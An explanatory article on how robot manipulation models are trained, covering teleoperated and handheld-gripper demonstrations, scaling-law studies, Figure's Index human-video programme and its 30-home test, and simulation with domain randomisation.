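Robot developers also pretrain on recordings from many robot tasks. Black and colleagues pretrained π0 on about 10,000 hours of these recordings, then fine-tuned it on 5 to more than 100 hours for each task. They argue that the carefully chosen demonstrations used for fine-tuning show a fluent way to do the job but contain few mistakes, so a policy trained only on them doesn't learn how to recover. The broader pretraining data is messier and includes recoveries.

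The Toyota team tested whether this kind of pretraining helps. It pretrained a policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, of which 545 hours came from its own 532 tasks and the rest from public datasets. It then compared three policies with the same architecture: one trained from scratch on a single task, the pretrained policy without fine-tuning, and the pretrained policy fine-tuned on that task. Like π0, all three generate movements from noise, but they use diffusion rather than flow matching.

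The tests were unusually careful for robotics. The people running them didn't know which policy was controlling the robot, and the order was random. Before each trial, they matched the objects on the table to a reference picture laid over the live camera image, so every policy started from nearly the same position. Each policy had 50 attempts at each real task under each set of conditions, and usually 200 in simulation. The results come from 1,800 real attempts and more than 47,000 simulated ones.

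With all tasks combined, the fine-tuned policy beat the single-task policy both in the real world and in simulation. Its advantage was clearest when conditions changed. On 16 simulated tasks from the pretraining, it was significantly better on three under normal conditions and on ten after the team changed things such as the lighting, textures and camera positions.

The team also estimates that a pretrained policy needs only a third to a fifth as much data on a new task to match a policy trained from scratch. The single-task policy never succeeded at setting a breakfast table, a task that was not in the pretraining data. The pretrained policy got further than the single-task policy even when the team fine-tuned it with only 15% of the demonstrations. In simulation, performance rose steadily as the team added pretraining data.

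π0 showed a similar pattern on a task that involved putting a plastic container in a microwave. With one hour of demonstrations it clearly beat methods trained from scratch, but with five hours it did about as well as they did. Pretraining seems to help most when demonstrations of the new task are scarce.

Without fine-tuning, the pretrained policy could do many tasks with one set of weights, but overall it was no better than the single-task policies in simulation, and worse on the real robots under normal conditions. The team suspects that part of the problem was the small network it used to process instructions. A later study involving Toyota Research Institute, *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026), uses a pretrained vision-language model and flow matching, as π0 does.

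Fine-tuning also sometimes made performance worse. On a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned policy did worse than the single-task policy and didn't move from its starting position in 89 of 200 attempts. After the tests, the team found that a coding error had wrongly rescaled some of the pretraining data. A smaller rerun in simulation suggested that the error made little difference under normal conditions and, if anything, had hurt the pretrained policy's performance when conditions changed.

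Even 50 attempts leave a lot of uncertainty. If a policy succeeds in 35 of 50, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 82%. If it succeeds in seven of ten, the range is about 35% to 93%. Black and colleagues ran ten trials per task, enough to reveal π0's large leads but not small differences. The Toyota team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring noise. Its own statistics don't account for the possibility that training the same policy again could produce a better or worse one.

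The study's absolute success rates are a poor guide to how useful the robots would be, because the team made the tasks hard, aiming for about 50% success so that differences would show. All the robots were pairs of arms with two-finger grippers working at a table. The study did not test whether pretraining saves as much data for a walking robot with five-fingered hands.

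## Demonstrations from teleoperated robots and handheld grippers

The most direct way to record a demonstration is to have a person drive the robot through the task. A session usually goes like this:

1. The operator moves a control device. Leader arms are small copies of the robot's arms, and each robot joint copies the angle of the matching joint. With a virtual reality headset and hand controllers, software tracks the operator's hands and calculates joint angles that put the robot's hands in the same place. Gloves can add the bend of each finger.
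2. The robot moves, and the operator watches it directly or through its cameras and corrects mistakes.
3. A computer stores the camera images, joint positions and commands, with the time of each.
4. Someone rearranges the objects for the next attempt, sorts out failed recordings and adds labels.

*π0.5*, by Black, Brown and colleagues, describes wheeled, two-armed robots with four cameras, one on each wrist and two on the body. At 50 commands a second, two minutes of tidying produces 6,000. Staff then label each stage with text such as "pick up the pillow" and draw boxes around the relevant objects. Some robots also record touch. All About Industries, a trade site, describes a centre in Zigong where operators in headsets drive Walker S2 humanoids that have pressure sensors in their fingertips and torque sensors in their joints.

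Teleoperated demonstrations match the robot most closely because they are recorded with the same cameras and joints that the policy will later use. They also contain only movements that the robot can make. But every operator needs a robot, and the robot has to be where the task is. Rest of World, a technology news site, followed a robot that X Square Robot sent to a Beijing flat to collect data. It spent an hour folding about three pieces of clothing, while a human housekeeper did most of the chores.

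### Recording without the robot

A handheld gripper is roughly the end of a robot's arm with a handle on it. A person squeezes its two fingers to pick things up, while a camera films from the angle the robot's wrist camera will later have. Software works out the gripper's path from how the surroundings shift in the video. The robot uses a similar gripper and camera, so its images roughly match the training images. The best-known handheld gripper is the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI).

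Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with UMI. About a tenth of the recordings were unusable. Tracking failed in dark rooms and in front of blank walls. When a door or drawer filled the view, the software wrongly registered the camera as stationary, so the team avoided tasks such as opening drawers. They also advise collectors to squeeze hard enough to deform the gripper's soft fingers slightly. This probably helps because the device records the fingers' position but not their force, and a robot that aims for a slightly tighter position will press on the object.

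A handheld gripper also records where the hand went but not how a robot arm could get there. A person can lean across a table into a pose that the robot can't reach. And because the gripper has only two fingers, its recordings don't include the finger movements a five-fingered hand needs to turn a screwdriver.

Sensor gloves record the movements of individual fingers by measuring how far each joint bends, and some also measure pressure. However, a robot's thumb rarely has the same length or position as a person's, so software has to translate the pose, and a small error can make a pinch miss. The MIT glove that Brooks praises avoids much of this problem by taking its readings from an attached robot hand, but this means that collecting demonstrations again requires some robot hardware.

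Demonstrations are cheaper to collect without a robot. The Standard's *Chinas embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data* reports that Chinese companies recruit UMI collectors on social media for around 20 yuan an hour, or 200 yuan (about $30) a day, to tighten screws, pick fruit or fold clothes in real workplaces and homes. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* reports that the robotics company Generalist AI uses wearable pincers that it calls "data hands".

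### China's training grounds

China seems to have put more public money into teleoperation than any other country. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) counts more than 70 "training grounds" in operation by the end of June 2026, with over 40 more planned or under construction. In these halls, robots repeatedly pick up bottles, slide trays into microwaves and scan parcels. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025) describes one in Beijing's Shijingshan district that covers 10,000 square metres and has full-size replicas of 16 settings. Training centres are also among the main users of the 12,800 humanoids that China made in 2025, according to MERICS, a German research institute on China.

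A centre in Wuhan employs 40 trainers and produces more than 20,000 usable pieces of data a day, according to People's Daily Online's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026). That is more than 500 per trainer, or less than a minute for each piece on average in an eight-hour shift, so the centre is mainly recording short, repeated actions.

Replicas limit variety, because each replica kitchen provides only one kitchen's layout and objects. Rest of World reports that since the start of 2026 developers have increasingly collected data in real homes, shops and factories, especially first-person video of people's hands. Tesla has also reportedly moved from teleoperation towards video. Xiong's *Data Hunger* mentions dozens of Tesla workers who act out motions for Optimus, though it is unclear how much teleoperation the company still does.

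### What 1,000 operators could record

Suppose 1,000 operators each produce six usable hours a day on 250 days a year:

1,000 × 6 × 250 = 1,500,000 hours

This comes to about 171 years of continuous experience. At The Standard's daily rate, the wages would be 50 million yuan, or a little over $7 million. Teleoperation would also need 1,000 robots. Even this workforce would take almost 600 years to collect Goldberg's 100,000 years of experience.

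Six usable hours per robot per day may be optimistic. *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Beijing base with more than 150 robots that has delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data to outside partners. That is about 200 hours per robot, or 33 days' work at six hours a day. Zhang doesn't say how long this took, and the base keeps some of its data, but the robots have probably been recording for longer than 33 days.

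Zhang also quotes an estimate by the brokerage GF Securities that a practically useful model needs at least 10 million hours of data, and that less than 5% of that exists worldwide. The 1,000 operators would need nearly seven years to record 10 million hours. The estimates of existing data are inconsistent, presumably because they count different things. The GF Securities estimate implies less than 500,000 hours worldwide, but another estimate in the article gives 500,000 for China alone, and Generalist AI has half a million hours of its own. The article also doesn't explain where the 10 million comes from. Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University, told Rest of World that it was "very unproven" that teleoperation and first-person video could produce robots able to work anywhere.

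### A new room teaches more than another repetition

A scaling law is a predictable fall in a model's error as data, model size or computation grows. Lin and colleagues looked for one by separately varying the number of places, objects and demonstrations. They recorded demonstrations of a task in up to 32 places, each with its own object, and tested the resulting policies on the same task in eight new places with new objects. Testers scored each attempt from 0 to 1 without knowing which policy they were watching.

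The distance from a perfect score followed a rough power law:

1 − *S* = β*N*^α

Here *S* is the average score, *N* is the number of places, and β and α are constants fitted to the results. For placing a computer mouse on its pad, the published scores give β ≈ 1.26 and α ≈ −0.68, so each doubling of the number of places cuts the gap to a perfect score by about 38%. The team predicted that reaching a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places, 37 times as many as it had tested. The curve was fitted to only six points.

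Repeating demonstrations in the same places helped much less than adding new places. On the mouse task, about 450 demonstrations from four places gave a score of 0.39, while about the same number spread over 32 places gave 0.85. In a pouring experiment with 16 places and 64 sets of objects, the score was 0.78 with 800 demonstrations and 0.73 with 6,400.

A likely reason is that a policy can succeed in one kitchen by relying on details that are constant there, such as the colour of the worktop. Correcting this takes recordings from a second kitchen rather than more from the first.

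The team then tried its recipe of 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places on two more tasks. Four people collected the data in an afternoon, and the robot succeeded 87.5% of the time at folding towels and 90% at unplugging chargers, again in new places with new objects. However, each policy could do only one task, and the tasks were fairly easy. For example, someone had already folded the towel several times, and the robot only had to fold it once more.

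*Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) tested other kinds of variety. It found that performance also follows a power law in the variety of tasks, but that variety among demonstrators could do harm, partly because they work at different speeds. It also found that a model pretrained on one type of robot could transfer to others, so data from many types wasn't essential.

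For a model that has to learn many skills, total hours matter too. In *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), the Chinese humanoid maker AgiBot trained versions of one model on 300 to 30,000 hours of data and tested them on 100 short tasks with new scenes and objects. Average success on AgiBot's main robot rose from 17.1% to 44.1%, with no sign of levelling off. All the versions started from components that AgiBot had pretrained on over 30,000 hours of data, so even the 300-hour version relied on far more than 300 hours in total.

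The models did best on the skills with the most data. AgiBot had 591 hours of robots passing objects from one hand to the other, and the largest model succeeded at this 70% of the time. It had only 16 hours of robots working zips, and the models failed all 240 attempts. Across skills, ten times as many hours was associated with about seven times the odds of success, equivalent to going from 30% to 75%. Because this compares different skills, it doesn't prove that recording more work with zips would bring the same gain. People may also record difficult skills least, and extra hours probably include more rooms and objects.

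Varied demonstrations don't guarantee precision. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) treats variety and precision as largely separate, so a policy could work in any kitchen and still not be precise enough to insert a plug. Gao and colleagues consider the gains from variety consistent across studies but note that controlled experiments are still rare.

### π0.5 in unfamiliar homes

π0.5, the successor to Physical Intelligence's π0, had only about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots, made in about 100 homes. These supplied 2.4% of the examples in its first stage of training. The rest came from:

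- single and paired arms fixed in place in many other homes, which are lighter and easier to move around than a mobile robot
- many types of robot doing many tasks in laboratories, including public datasets
- labels that break a job such as "clean the bedroom" into steps
- images from the web with captions, questions and object locations

In a second stage, people also coached the robot through jobs by choosing each step for it in words.

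Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in the training data. It put dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket and items in a drawer, and these tasks often took two to five minutes. They report that it succeeded consistently, though their score gives partial credit, so a robot that moved half the dishes would get about 50%.

The more controlled tests took place in mock kitchens and bedrooms, also new to the robot. Performance generally rose as the number of training locations increased from 3 to 104, even though every version trained on the same number of distinct samples. With 104 locations, the model did about as well as one that had also trained on data from the test rooms. This is strong evidence that training in more places helps, at least for tidying. But a model trained without the other data sources did much worse, so the 104 locations weren't enough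 on their own.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) gives success rates for moving a requested object to the right place after the team removed one source at a time:

| Training data | Familiar kinds of object | Unfamiliar kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without web data | 82% | 74% |
| Without laboratory data from other robots | 67% | 49% |
| Without fixed arms in other homes | 57% | 31% |

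The web data helped only with unfamiliar kinds of object. Removing the fixed arms' data hurt performance most, but this may be because it also removed all the homes those arms had worked in, rather than because it left fewer types of robot. The result may therefore not contradict the finding that data from several types of robot isn't essential.

π0.5 still made mistakes that more rooms might not fix. It struggled with unfamiliar drawer handles, lost sight of a spill behind its own arm, and sometimes opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly. It also used two-finger grippers, so its results say little about five-fingered hands.

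### What GEN-0's scaling law predicts

In November 2025, Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* described a model trained on 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation. The data came from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, and the company was adding over 10,000 hours a week using thousands of robots and collection devices. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early, while those with 6 billion or more kept improving.

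Generalist pretrained models on different amounts of data, fine-tuned each on the same tasks and found that the error followed a power law:

*L*(*D*) = (*D*_c / *D*)^α

*D* is the number of recorded movement sequences in pretraining, and *D*_c and α are constants fitted for each set of tasks. Doubling *D* multiplies the error by 2^−α. If α were 0.1, doubling the data would cut the error by about 7%, and halving the error would take 1,024 times as much data. In the formula, the error approaches zero as *D* grows. That can't be strictly right, because people do the same task in different ways and no model can predict every choice.

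*L* measures how far the model's predicted next action is from what a person did in recordings kept out of training, not whether the robot finishes the task. In the earlier example of a mug that a gripper can grasp from either side, aiming straight at the mug gave a lower squared error than committing to one side. *L* also doesn't capture how small errors build up on a real robot, because each prediction starts from what the person did rather than from the result of the model's earlier predictions.

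The evidence on how well such errors predict success is mixed. In one of Lin and colleagues' experiments, error and score were almost perfectly correlated. In another, a policy with an error of 0.0049 scored 0.72 on the robot, while one with a larger error of 0.006 scored 0.90. *EgoScale* (2026), a study of pretraining on human video, found that prediction error strongly predicted real performance. The measure may work better for comparing amounts of data than for comparing training methods.

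Generalist also ran blind tests on real robots, and average success rose with more pretraining data even when it fine-tuned the models on only 5.6 hours of task recordings. These tests are better evidence than the error curve, but the published power law is for error, so a customer can't use it to work out how many hours of data would bring a robot to 99% success. GEN-0 reached 99% in certain cases. Its best results came from combining all the pretraining data with over 550 hours of task-specific recordings, which is more than π0.5's entire mobile-robot dataset.

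## Learning from video of people at work

Someone folding towels at home can record a demonstration with a camera strapped to their head, without a robot or a special gripper. This first-person video, which researchers call egocentric, shows the hands and the towel from roughly where a humanoid's head camera would be. It is easier to collect than the recordings described so far, but it contains no robot movements, so developers have to infer them.

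### Turning video into robot movements

A typical process has five steps:

1. Software discards clips that are too dark or blurred, or that don't show the hands.
2. Tracking software estimates where the camera and the wrists are in every frame, and how far each finger joint bends.
3. A person or a vision-language model adds captions, such as "lift the near corner of the towel".
4. A program converts the person's wrist and finger positions into joint angles for the robot, a step called retargeting.
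5. Developers train the model on the results, then fine-tune it on a smaller number of demonstrations from the robot itself.

Some developers do the fourth step last. *EgoVLA* (2025) describes a model that learns from human wrist and finger poses, which a program then converts for the robot. For the arm, the survey *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) explains, the conversion uses inverse kinematics, a calculation that finds joint angles to put the robot's wrist where the person's wrist was. For the fingers, a common method is to choose the joint angles *q* that minimise

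Σᵢ ‖*f*ᵢ(*q*) − *x*ᵢ‖²

Here *x*ᵢ is the position of the person's fingertip *i* relative to the wrist, and *f*ᵢ(*q*) is where the robot's matching fingertip would be. The program always returns the closest pose it can find, even if that pose leaves the robot's thumb and finger too far apart to hold the towel.

EgoVLA was trained on a large amount of human video, but it still needed fine-tuning on a moderate amount of robot data before it could control a robot. The human video also needed labels for the hands and wrists, which most video lacks. Labelled video is becoming easier to get because virtual reality headsets and camera glasses can track hands as they record.

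A model can also learn from video without copying any movements. The survey describes R3M, an earlier system that used first-person video only to learn a better way of representing images. Robots that used R3M did over 20% better at manipulation than robots trained from scratch.

### Where the human body gets in the way

The embodiment gap is the mismatch between the body that produced the data and the robot's body. *EgoWAM* (2026) explains how this gap can make human video harmful. In the simplest approach, one policy learns to copy both human and robot movements. The human video shows some things that would help any robot, such as which corner of a towel to lift. But the policy learns this only by copying how a human arm lifts the corner, and if the robot can't make that movement, adding the video lowers its performance.

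EgoWAM addresses this problem by also training the model to predict how the scene will change. A corner of cloth rises and folds over in much the same way whether fingers or a gripper lift it, so these predictions transfer between human and robot bodies. In the tests, this approach benefited more consistently from large amounts of everyday video than copying movements did. Nvidia's GR00T 2, presented in November 2026, also predicts future video and robot movements together. According to Le Fil Robotique's *NVIDIA GR00T 2 transfère des compétences humaines aux robots* (2026), it can learn human skills with five demonstrations per task.

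The gap matters much less for walking around a home. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a version of Helix that learned to follow commands such as "go to the fridge" from human video alone, with no robot demonstrations. Figure recorded the video in homes owned by Brookfield, a property company with more than 100,000 homes. The model only had to output how fast the robot's body should move and turn. The path of a head-worn camera provides this almost directly, regardless of how the person's legs move. Grasping has no such shortcut, because whether a grasp holds depends on the exact positions of the fingers.

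Video also doesn't record force. When someone stretches a fitted sheet over the corner of a mattress, the camera records the path of the hands but not how hard they pull. A robot that follows the same path with a weaker grip will lose hold of the sheet. Figure had already found force readings useful for sorting parcels, and its *Scaling Helix* describes adding them to the policy's inputs as a basic sense of touch. Helix 02 also takes in readings from fingertip sensors. Ordinary video contains no such readings, so a model has to learn to use them later, from robot data.

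### Robot data can make human video more useful

*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, published by Physical Intelligence in late 2025, examined when human video helps a robot. The company pretrained several models on different amounts and varieties of robot data and left one without robot pretraining. It then added the same human video when fine-tuning each one. The tests included apartments, kinds of object and a type of task that the robot data didn't cover.

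Human video helped more as the robot pretraining became more varied. On a task involving eggs, the robot did not succeed with varied pretraining alone, but adding human video of the task improved the results significantly.

To look for an explanation, Physical Intelligence examined the models' features, the long lists of numbers that a neural network computes from each image. In models with little or no pretraining, the features of human and robot recordings were very different, so training on one probably had little effect on how the model handled the other. With large and varied pretraining, the features were much more similar, although the developers had not trained the model to match them. A model trained on many robot bodies may process a human hand as if it were another robot body.

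This suggests that human video adds to robot data rather than replacing it, and that companies with the least robot data may gain the least from human video. However, the study tested human video only in fine-tuning, whereas Figure pretrains on video of people and fine-tunes on robot data. Figure's robots also have five-fingered hands and a head camera at about human height, which may make human video easier to match to robot data.

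### Index collects 1,800 years of video a year

Figure first tried to buy video of people, but found that suppliers couldn't provide enough with the variety and quality it wanted. In May 2026 it quietly released an app that pays people to film themselves working, and in August it relaunched the app as Index. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports 264,000 downloads in 108 countries, more than 44,000 weekly users and over 16 million uploaded videos. People record themselves cooking, making beds, stocking shelves, changing oil and cleaning out cat litter.

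The uploads go through five stages:

1. Automatic filters check the technical and visual quality and whether the content makes sense.
2. Human analysts audit samples from individual users to catch people who are trying to trick the filters.
3. Software compares each segment with those already accepted and discards near-duplicates.
4. Quotas for each task, and for groups of similar videos, keep common chores from dominating.
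5. Software adds captions at several levels of detail.

Figure doesn't explain in this announcement how it tracks hands or converts their movements for the robot.

At launch, Index was receiving 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day. At that rate, it would receive as many hours in five weeks as the 1,000 teleoperators in the earlier calculation would record in a year.

At its launch rate, Index would need about 56 years to collect Goldberg's 100,000 years of data. At the rate it had reached by September, 35 minutes of video a second, it would need about 48. Figure says it is on a path to 100 times the scale. If that refers to the launch upload rate, Index would receive 180,000 years of video a year and pass Goldberg's total in under seven months.

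These numbers are for uploads before filtering, and Figure hasn't said what share it keeps. If it kept half, the 56 years would become 111, and the seven months would become 13. A year of human video is also less useful for training a robot than the year of robot operation Goldberg had in mind.

The variety is harder to judge. Every 1,000 hours of Index contains 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments. That is almost nine hours per environment, whereas π0.5's mobile robots spent about four hours in each home. The comparison is loose, since an "environment" might be a single room. It is also unclear from these figures how many of the 116 environments had already appeared in the previous 1,000 hours.

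Figure had paid contributors $15 million by the launch. If uploads had run at the full rate for all four months, that would be about $3 an hour, similar to what Chinese collectors earn with handheld grippers. Uploads presumably started more slowly, so the real average was probably higher. Even at $3 an hour, Figure's target of a hundred times the full rate would cost over $4 billion a year. The company has committed a little over $1 billion to data and computing combined for the next 12 months, so it would have to pay less per hour or spend more to reach the target.

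Privacy is another open problem. Contributors film inside homes and workplaces, and Figure's examples include serving guests in a café. Figure doesn't explain in the announcement how it gets consent from other people in the videos or what it does with their faces.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

On 17 September 2026 Figure published its first large test of what Index contributes. It had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in Figure 03 robots, running Helix 2.5, to make beds, fold towels and put away toys. Brett Adcock (2026), the company's founder and chief executive, posted four hours of video from the homes. Park's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a detailed Korean account of Figure's technical write-up, explains the method.

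Figure called the test "zero-shot", though only the homes and objects were new to the robot. Figure had fine-tuned a separate policy for each of the three tasks on demonstrations from other places, and it used those policies unchanged in all 30 homes. It collected no data in the homes. The robots used each home's own beds, sofas and folding surfaces. Figure set aside toys, towels and bedding for the test, and an AI model and then human reviewers checked that none of them had appeared in the task data.

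The testing was blind. Before each trial, people scattered the toys over floors, sofas and tables, left the towels crumpled or messed up the bedding. The robot got no credit for finishing part of a job. It also failed if a person had to step in for safety or if it exceeded the time limit, which was one minute per toy, three per towel, and one for each pillow and each side of the duvet.

Each model had 140 attempts at each task:

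| Task | What counted as success | With Index | Without Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners at the top of the bed, duvet spread out | 94 (67%) | 16 (11%) |
| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in the basket | 87 (62%) | 12 (9%) |
| Tidying toys | All 13–15 toys in the basket | 56 (40%) | 7 (5%) |
| All 420 attempts | | 237 (56%) | 35 (8%) |

Figure's text gives 9% for the model without Index, but the counts in its chart come to 8.3%. Either way, the gap between the two models is far too large to be chance, and they differed only in their pretraining.

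All-or-nothing scoring makes the robot look worse at handling single objects than it is. If it has the same chance *p* of dealing with each of 14 toys, independently of the others, its chance of finishing the job is *p*¹⁴. A 40% success rate then implies that *p* is about 94%. The model without Index would have managed about 81% of toys. By the same reasoning, Index raised success on each towel from about 54% to 89%. So tidying toys had the lowest success rate probably because it required the most steps in a row, rather than because toys are hard to pick up.

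The robots often recovered from mistakes. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes one that failed to grasp the last toy and tried again from another angle. Others stepped back to reposition themselves or walked round the bed to fix the far side. They were slow, though, taking more than five minutes to fold four towels.

According to Figure, none of the three tasks made up more than 1.90% of the Index data used for pretraining. In a dataset this size, that can still be a lot. At the launch rate, 1.90% of a single day's uploads would be about 820 hours, twice π0.5's entire mobile-robot dataset, so the model had probably seen a great many people fold towels. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) instead takes the small percentage to mean that the robots had almost nothing to rely on in each home.

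The homes may also have been easier than ones where people live. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) says they looked like 30 well-lit show homes. 爱范儿 points out that a rented house may not have Lego on the carpet or charging cables between the sofa cushions. DeepTech深科技's *机器人进家门就能直接干活？* (2026) notes that π0.5 had worked in unfamiliar homes a year and a half earlier. The new part was using a full humanoid, which had to walk, balance and use both hands, in ten times as many real homes.

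### What eight times as much video predicts

Figure also reported a scaling law for human video. It pretrained four models of the same size on four sets of Index data, each twice as large as the previous set and containing it. It then fine-tuned all four on the same robot data and measured how well they predicted the next movement in recordings kept out of training.

The error fell with every doubling. Figure used the first three models to forecast the error of the fourth before training it, and the forecast was off by 0.54% of the total change in error between 1× and 8×. If the error had fallen from 1.00 to 0.80, for example, the forecast would have been off by about 0.001.

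This is good evidence that more human video improves a humanoid's predictions, at least over this range. However, the experiment covers only three doublings, and increasing the amount of video another 100 times would take between six and seven more. Figure is betting that the trend continues, having committed $3.5 billion to computing power for Helix, starting in the second half of 2027.

As with GEN-0, a lower prediction error doesn't show how often the robots would succeed, since a model can match the long reach more closely and still miss the pinch. Even when skill does improve, success on complete jobs doesn't rise in proportion. In the toy calculation, going from 94% to 97% on each toy would raise complete success from about 40% to 65%, and reaching 90% would take more than 99% on each toy. Prediction error could therefore fall smoothly while success jumps suddenly, or while it stays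 flat for a long time because one difficult movement keeps failing.

Figure could test the connection by trying all four models in the same homes, but it has published success rates for only two cases, with Index and without. *EgoScale* found a close link between error and performance, which is a reason to expect some improvement but doesn't indicate how much.

### Does 56% count as generalisation?

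极客公园 reports that two roboticists soon criticised the trial. One of them, Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded the motion-control company Synapticon and is now developing humanoid systems, praised Figure for publishing its success rates but argued that they prove imitation learning doesn't generalise. In his view, a system generalises only if it works every time in a new place, and this one failed 44% of the time.

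Ensslen's definition makes reliability part of generalisation. A robot that folded towels successfully in 56% of its attempts, both in its own laboratory and in an unfamiliar home, would be unreliable, but its success rate would not have fallen in the new setting.

Figure has published a comparison of Helix 2.5 in unfamiliar homes with a Helix 02 policy trained for the same task on data from the place where it was tested. 华尔街见闻 reports that Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate with half as much task data. If so, many of the failures probably came from the difficulty of the work rather than the new surroundings. The evidence is limited because it covers one task and two different models. A better test would run Helix 2.5 in some of the homes that supplied its task data.

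The comparison with the model without Index also counts against Ensslen's argument. Both models learned by imitation from the same task data. The model without Index failed over 90% of the time, as he would expect, but pretraining on other people's chores made Helix 2.5 succeed almost seven times as often. A narrower version of his argument could still hold, because the trial didn't test the robot on chores it hadn't trained for.

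Tony Zhao's criticism is harder to answer. Zhao, who runs Sunday Robotics, the developer of a rival home robot, wrote that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability, and he focused on the 183 failures. If a robot running Helix 2.5 attempted all three chores every day and the results were independent, it would finish all of them about one day in six. On the other days, the owner would have to find and fix what had gone wrong. Sunday's own model, ACT-2, succeeded in 99.1% of clothes-folding attempts, though each attempt involved only one garment.

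The best reply to Zhao is that Figure was testing only the first stage of training. Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robots to develop as language models did, with broad imitation first and then reinforcement learning to improve the results. He thinks much of the reinforcement learning will have to take place in simulation. DeepTech深科技 likewise sees Figure's emphasis on breadth and Sunday's on reliability as compatible, since a home robot will need both. But Figure hasn't yet shown that reinforcement learning can raise 56% to a level a household could depend on.

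## Simulation and generated video as training data

A robot learning to fold towels by trial and error in a real home would need someone to crumple the towel after every attempt. A physics simulator, a program that calculates how objects move and collide, can reset the scene instantly and run thousands of attempts at once. But simulated physics and images differ from real ones (the "reality gap"), so a skill that works in the simulator may fail on the robot.

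### Practising in thousands of slightly different worlds

A typical training run repeats four steps:

1. The simulator starts thousands of copies of the robot and its surroundings, each with slightly different physics.
2. In every copy, the policy reads the simulated sensors and moves the simulated motors.
3. A program scores each attempt, for example with points for staying upright and a penalty for jerky movements.
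4. The training program adjusts the policy to make high-scoring actions more likely.

Varying the physics in the first step is known as domain randomisation. Let ξ = (μ, *m*, *d*) be the friction, mass and motor delay in one simulated world. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

*J*(π) = E_ξ [ E( *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … | π, ξ ) ]

The inner part is the expected score in one world, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The outer part averages this score over all the worlds the simulator might draw.

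Suppose a gripper lifts a half-kilogram glass by squeezing its sides. Two fingers that each press with force *F* can support a weight of 2μ*F*, where μ is the coefficient of friction. The glass weighs 4.9 newtons, so *F* must be at least 2.45/μ. If μ is always 0.8 in the simulator and training penalises hard squeezing, the policy will learn to press with about 3.1 newtons per finger. A real glass that is slightly wet might have a μ of 0.5 and need 4.9 newtons per finger, so the robot would drop it.

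If the simulator now draws the friction coefficient μ uniformly from 0.4 to 1.0, and awards one point for holding the glass minus 0.05 for each newton of grip force, a grip of 3.1 newtons holds the glass in only 35% of simulations and scores 0.2 on average. A grip of just over 6.1 newtons always holds it and scores 0.69. The policy therefore learns the firmer grip, which also works on the wet glass.

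This robustness requires the robot to squeeze a dry glass twice as hard as necessary, with a force that could crush a paper cup. The robot would still drop a glass with a μ of 0.3, which is outside the training range. Maximising an average can also produce a policy that fails in unusual cases. With a penalty of 0.14 per newton, the best grip would be 5.4 newtons, and the robot would drop the glass in the slipperiest 9% of worlds. A policy that uses touch sensors could avoid much of this trade-off by starting with a gentle grip and tightening it when the glass slips.

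### Why this works for walking

Figure trained System 0, the balance controller in Helix 02, in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments with extensive domain randomisation. The policy learned to imitate over 1,000 hours of human motion, so engineers did not have to design separate reward functions for walking, turning, crouching and reaching.

If each environment ran only at real speed, the simulator would produce about 23 years of practice an hour and pass Goldberg's 100,000 years in six months. But all of that practice would be in moving and balancing, so it would do little to close the data gap for hands.

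Walking is well suited to simulation because a robot's body is mostly rigid parts of known length and mass, and its feet touch the floor in only a few places. System 0 uses no images, so the simulated world doesn't have to look real. Engineers can randomise the few main unknowns, such as floor friction and motor strength. This also covers small differences between individual robots, so one policy can run on the whole fleet.

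### What simulators get wrong about hands

*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), by ByteDance's Seed research group, explains why this success hasn't carried over easily to hands. Simulators mostly treat objects as rigid and simplify their surfaces. When a hand turns a bottle, several soft fingertips press, roll and slide on it at once, and the forces depend on how each one deforms. Calculating these forces accurately in thousands of parallel simulations would take too long, so simulators approximate them. Cloth is even harder to simulate, because a towel can bend almost anywhere and press against itself.

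Finger motors add further errors because their gears have some play and their torque falls as they speed up. Most robot hands measure the current in each motor rather than the torque at the joint. The ByteDance team pressed on the real and simulated fingertips to match current to torque, then randomised the gear play and motor strength during training.

Trial and error can make a simulator's mistakes more harmful, because the policy is rewarded for exploiting them. If simulated friction is unrealistically high, a precarious two-finger pinch may score well in simulation but fail on the robot. The team reduced this problem by turning the hand palm up and dropping objects into it, which favours grasps that wrap all the fingers around the object.

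*DexSim2Real* (2026) measured how much success policies lose when they move to a real robot. It compared ordinary domain randomisation with a method that uses a pretrained model to tune the randomisation, partly by judging how realistic the simulated images look:

| Task | Training method | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | Ordinary randomisation | 93.2% | 71.5% |
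| Pick and place | Tuned randomisation | 96.8% | 92.3% |
| Turning an object in the hand | Ordinary randomisation | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| Turning an object in the hand | Tuned randomisation | 81.4% | 71.2% |

Under both methods the loss was larger for turning an object in the hand, which involves more complicated contact.

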